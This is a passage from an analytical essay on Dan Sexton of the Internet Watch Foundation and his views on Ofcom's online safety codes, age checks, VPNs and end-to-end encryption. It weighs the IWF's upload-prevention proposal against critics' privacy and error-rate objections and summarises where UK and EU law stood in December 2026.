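He was less happy with one of Ofcom's thresholds, which applied measures only to services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Sexton called such figures "rather arbitrary". A site where 600,000 UK users traded abuse images could escape the measures, and the children in those images might live anywhere. The IWF also does most of its work on what he called the "old-style internet", away from the big platforms. He wanted a lower threshold, but he would rather start with an imperfect one and adjust it than wait for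 a better one.

Keenan raised the problem of cost when discussing live streaming and human moderators, not the threshold. He said that Ofcom expected some smaller companies to leave the market, and that expensive duties protect large companies from new competitors. Cost is a weaker objection to hash matching than to hiring moderators, because the IWF already gives small platforms a free checking tool.

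Sexton wanted companies to tell each other which users they had banned for sharing illegal material. He said a ban hurts someone who has spent ten years building a business on a platform, but a determined offender will open an account somewhere else. If companies shared bans, however, mistaken ones could spread too. In 2022 the New York Times reported that a father had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals at a nurse's request, and Google's software had classified the picture as abuse. The police cleared him, but Google did not give him back his accounts. If Google had shared the ban, he might have lost his accounts with all the other companies as well.

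Sexton also asked Ofcom to implement the clear-cut measures against CSAM first. He feared that a dispute over an algorithm that suppressed lawful speech could delay work on abuse images, about which hardly anyone disagrees. When one of the peers raised the complaint of the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity, that Ofcom's step-by-step method was too slow, he accepted that some victims will have grown up before a measure takes effect. He still thought the method was right, because other countries were watching Britain and a failure "could set back regulation for years". He admitted he could not yet say the new rules had made things better.

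Kira's evidence suggests a problem with this patience. She argued that Ofcom's codes largely describe what the biggest companies already do. A company that follows them is safe from enforcement, so it has little reason to look for new risks or do more than the codes require. Keenan worried, conversely, that companies would remove lawful speech to be sure of complying. He also warned that nobody yet knew whether automated tools could handle political content. Sexton's wish to keep CSAM separate from the harder cases fits well with Keenan's warning but does not address Kira's argument about the codes.

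### Age checks and VPNs

Two months earlier, pornography sites had begun checking the ages of British visitors, and some providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) reported an 1,800% rise in downloads. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, where the site doesn't have to check. One peer asked whether anything could stop children from using VPNs.

Sexton thought the rise in VPN use was no reason to abandon age checks. The checks are not meant to stop adults from using a VPN to watch legal pornography, and he had seen no evidence of how many of the new users were children. He said it would be good if the checks stopped even half the children who had been watching pornography. He was more concerned about a nine-year-old who stumbles on pornography than about a 17-year-old who gets round the checks. He suggested that app stores and VPN providers could check ages too if children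 were using VPNs.

He was right that a count of downloads doesn't show the users' ages, but his figure of "half" was also hypothetical. Keenan said there was no evidence yet on whether the checks worked. He thought the public distrusted them because they were introduced suddenly, with little explanation of who would do the checking or how. Sexton disagreed that it was sudden, since earlier plans for age checks had been repeatedly delayed.

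### From objecting to encryption to working around it

In *Not all Encryption is the same* (March 2022), Sexton praised the ordinary encryption that protects web browsing, banking and email. This encryption stops outsiders from reading data on its way to a company, but the company can still read the data and check it for known abuse images. End-to-end encryption also prevents the company from reading the data, so these checks stop working.

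Sexton argued that the extra privacy from end-to-end encryption had "quite limited" benefits on social media. He asked companies to look at other ways of improving privacy before adopting it, at least until they had detection tools that worked with it. He cited the first half of 2021, when Meta stopped scanning its platforms in the EU because of a change in privacy law. Reports of child sexual abuse material from the EU to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house, fell by 58%.

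The fall is good evidence that automatic scanning produces a large share of the reports, but it doesn't show how many of the missing reports would have led the police to an offender. Sexton also undersold the benefits of end-to-end encryption. The IWF itself now accepts that such encryption keeps messages secret even if someone hacks the company.

In November 2022, Sexton took the problem to a London meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Encryption was also making it harder for internet providers to block web pages. In his slides, *Is Privacy Preserving Web Filtering Possible?*, he asked whether engineers could design a filter that did not compromise users' privacy. He presented this as a challenge and did not propose a design.

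In March 2023 he held a second discussion at the IETF's meeting in Yokohama, and 30 to 40 people came. He told them that software can compare two web addresses without revealing anything useful about either. They spent much of the time on Google's Safe Browsing, which checks addresses against a list of dangerous sites. Some thought that being able to turn Safe Browsing off mostly removed the worry about a "slippery slope" towards censorship. Others complained that the IETF had already had this argument. Sexton replied that he had not been there for it, and that new laws in Britain and the EU were a reason to have it again. He decided not to hold another meeting until he had a draft standard to discuss.

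In his account of the visit on RIPE Labs, a site read by network engineers, Sexton described a "cyberlibertarian strand" among the IETF's established members. In the IWF's annual report, he wrote only that his presentation had created "healthy debate". Daniel Karrenberg, a founder of RIPE, told him in the RIPE Labs comments that asking a group to reopen old decisions without first studying them "will get you nowhere". Andrew Campling defended Sexton, arguing that the IETF does make policy and cannot ignore new laws. Farzaneh Badii (2023), in *New on RIPE Labs*, doubted that the IWF counted as civil society. She argued that the charity blamed encryption for the failings of its own intrusive methods and presented children's safety as conflicting with their privacy, which is also their right.

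### How upload prevention works

By October 2025 the IWF had a more definite proposal. In *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025), the charity demanded that every service with end-to-end encryption also adopt upload prevention. Sexton is not named as the paper's author, but he promoted it publicly.

When someone attaches a photograph to an encrypted message, the app would compute the photograph's hash on the phone before encryption and compare it with a list of hashes of confirmed CSAM. In one design, the list is stored on the phone and nothing leaves the device during the check. In another, the phone sends a disguised query to a server, which can return only "match" or "no match" and never receives the photograph. The IWF also describes a hybrid, with part of the list on the phone and the rest on a server.

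If there is a match, the app blocks the photograph. Otherwise, it encrypts the photograph and sends it as usual. The company cannot see the photograph in either case.

The IWF does not specify whether the app tells anyone about a match. If the app only blocks the file, the company does not have to learn anything, but the sender keeps the picture and no investigation follows. If the app reports the match, the company learns something about the content of a private message. American companies must report suspected CSAM once they know of it, so a system that tells them about matches could easily become a reporting system.

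Sexton has said he would not hand the whole list to a one-person start-up, but storing it on phones would put a protected copy on millions of devices. The IWF says the mixed design reduces the risk.

In the IWF's *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’* (2025), Sexton overstated the evidence when he called upload prevention "a safety feature that is proven to work". Hash matching has a long record on ordinary services, but the paper's examples from encrypted ones are malware checks and link previews. Its closest precedent is a system that Apple designed to look for abuse images but never launched. These examples are evidence that engineers can build upload prevention, but not that it works well on a messaging service with billions of users.

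### The case against it

Critics call the method client-side scanning, and their basic complaint is that it defeats the purpose of encryption without breaking the encryption itself. People use end-to-end encryption so that only the recipient can examine what they send, but with client-side scanning a program examines it first on someone else's behalf. In 2021, a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

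The IWF answers that nobody decrypts the message and that apps already process files and links before encrypting them. The comparison describes the software accurately, but users generally want virus warnings and can turn off a tool like Safe Browsing. An off switch reassured some of the engineers in Yokohama, but upload prevention can't have one because offenders would use it.

In a reply to Sexton's article on the IETF's mailing list, *Re: Approaching the IETF*, a participant who signed himself Keith compared Sexton's argument about private matching to saying that a secure front door makes the ground-floor windows safe. He argued that comparing two hashes may be perfectly private, but people still choose the list, write the app and decide what happens after a match. He proposed testing any such system by asking whether, if it turned out to do more harm than good, anyone could stop it without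 relying on the people who benefit from it.

Critics therefore fear that governments would add other material to the list. The cryptographer Bart Preneel made this objection to the EU's proposed law on child sexual abuse, according to a summary that giovane passed on in another reply. Preneel warned that undemocratic governments could use the technology to look for criticism of themselves.

Sexton's evidence supports the technical part of this objection. He told the Lords that hash matching is "agnostic to the harm type" and works the same way for terrorist material or intimate pictures. The IWF's safeguard is an audited review of each image by at least two people. This limits what goes on the IWF's own list, but it cannot stop a government from ordering a company to load a different list. The IWF also plans to share data on some lawful images of children, which weakens that limit.

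### How often would it be wrong?

The IWF gives no error rate for upload prevention. As an illustration, if people sent a billion images a day through a service and the system wrongly matched one innocent image in ten million, it would block about 100 innocent images a day, or 36,500 a year.

Whether that is a lot depends on how many real matches there are. If one image in a million is known CSAM, the system would find about 1,000 a day, and roughly one match in eleven would be wrong. If the rate is only one in 100 million, it would find 10 a day, and ten matches in eleven would be wrong.

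Cryptographic hashes would produce almost no false matches, but they would miss altered copies. On ordinary services, Sexton wants a human moderator to deal with doubtful cases. On an encrypted service, the moderator cannot see the picture, so a sender who wanted a mistake corrected would probably have to reveal the image.

Much larger numbers often appear in this debate. In *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, the security researcher Ross Anderson (2022) calculated that if software examined the EU's ten billion daily messages and wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for each of Europe's 1.6 million police officers. But Anderson was writing about software that reads text for signs of grooming. His calculation is a strong argument against that software but has little bearing on matching known images. Anderson also cites the father whose toddler's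 picture misled Google, but that error came from a system that judges new pictures. A new family photograph would not be on the Hash List, though a perceptual hash could still match it by accident.

### Would it protect children?

Preneel also expected serious criminals to get round the checks easily. The IWF argues that encrypted services need protection, citing a survey of more than 30,000 offenders in which many said they chose end-to-end encrypted apps because the risk of being caught seemed lower. But the survey also suggests that some offenders would move to an app without the checks. The IWF wants all services to have them, though that would still leave software whose makers ignore the law. Sexton has defended age checks by arguing that a measure can be worthwhile even if some people get round it, and the same argument applies here. Upload prevention could stop careless offenders and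 keep old pictures from circulating so widely.

Anderson's broader objection was that image scanning takes attention from the places where most abuse happens. He cited a Canadian study of 150 people whose abuse had been recorded and put online. Where there were several abusers, the main one was a family member in 82% of cases. Anderson would rather spend money on social workers, child benefit and better ways for children to report abuse. He also distrusted the IWF's figures, because the charity depends on companies' subscriptions and because those companies have a reason to report anything doubtful to protect themselves.

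The IWF replies that an image harms the person in it again each time it circulates. That harm is real wherever the abuse took place, and a social worker cannot undo it. Anderson's argument is stronger against replacing local child protection with scanning than against doing both. He conceded that a search for known images at least targets a specific crime, unlike software that reads everyone's conversations.

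### Where the law stands in December 2026

Under British law, Ofcom does not have to require technically unfeasible measures. The IWF fears that companies will use this as an excuse. In *How Upload Prevention Protects Children Online* (2025), it asked Ofcom to keep reviewing what is feasible. It also asked the government for a further law on private messaging.

On 16 November 2026, Ofcom finished the rules on which Sexton had given evidence. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that Ofcom said it had no power under the Act "to regulate devices". Large platforms will have to look for new CSAM as well as known images, but only in what users share publicly. Platforms will also have to permanently ban adults who share CSAM or groom children, with exceptions for victims. If Parliament approves, the rules take effect in February 2027.

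Two of Ofcom's decisions are close to what Sexton wanted. It extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. It also dropped a plan for automatic fraud detection, because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools that detect CSAM images. That resembles his advice to start with what is clear and works, though it doesn't show that he persuaded anyone.

Under section 121 of the Act, Ofcom could still order a company to scan private messages with a particular tool, or to develop a tool for doing so. Any tool it orders a company to use must first be accredited against the government's accuracy standards. Those standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. In May it had backed accreditation by audit and rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for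 online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Independent tests would have helped to settle the argument about error rates.

A temporary EU law lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028, but it does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. Negotiators had provisionally left those out of the permanent law as well. The European Parliament wants searches to require a judge's approval, target particular suspects and look only for known material. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for new images and grooming too.

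The EU may now stop excluding encrypted messages from its rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that the Irish presidency of the EU's Council had proposed removing the rules' explicit protection for end-to-end encryption. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December but had not agreed on the main points when Reuter wrote. Even if the Irish proposal succeeds, this part of the law would only permit companies to check messages before encryption, whereas the IWF wants every encrypted service to do so.
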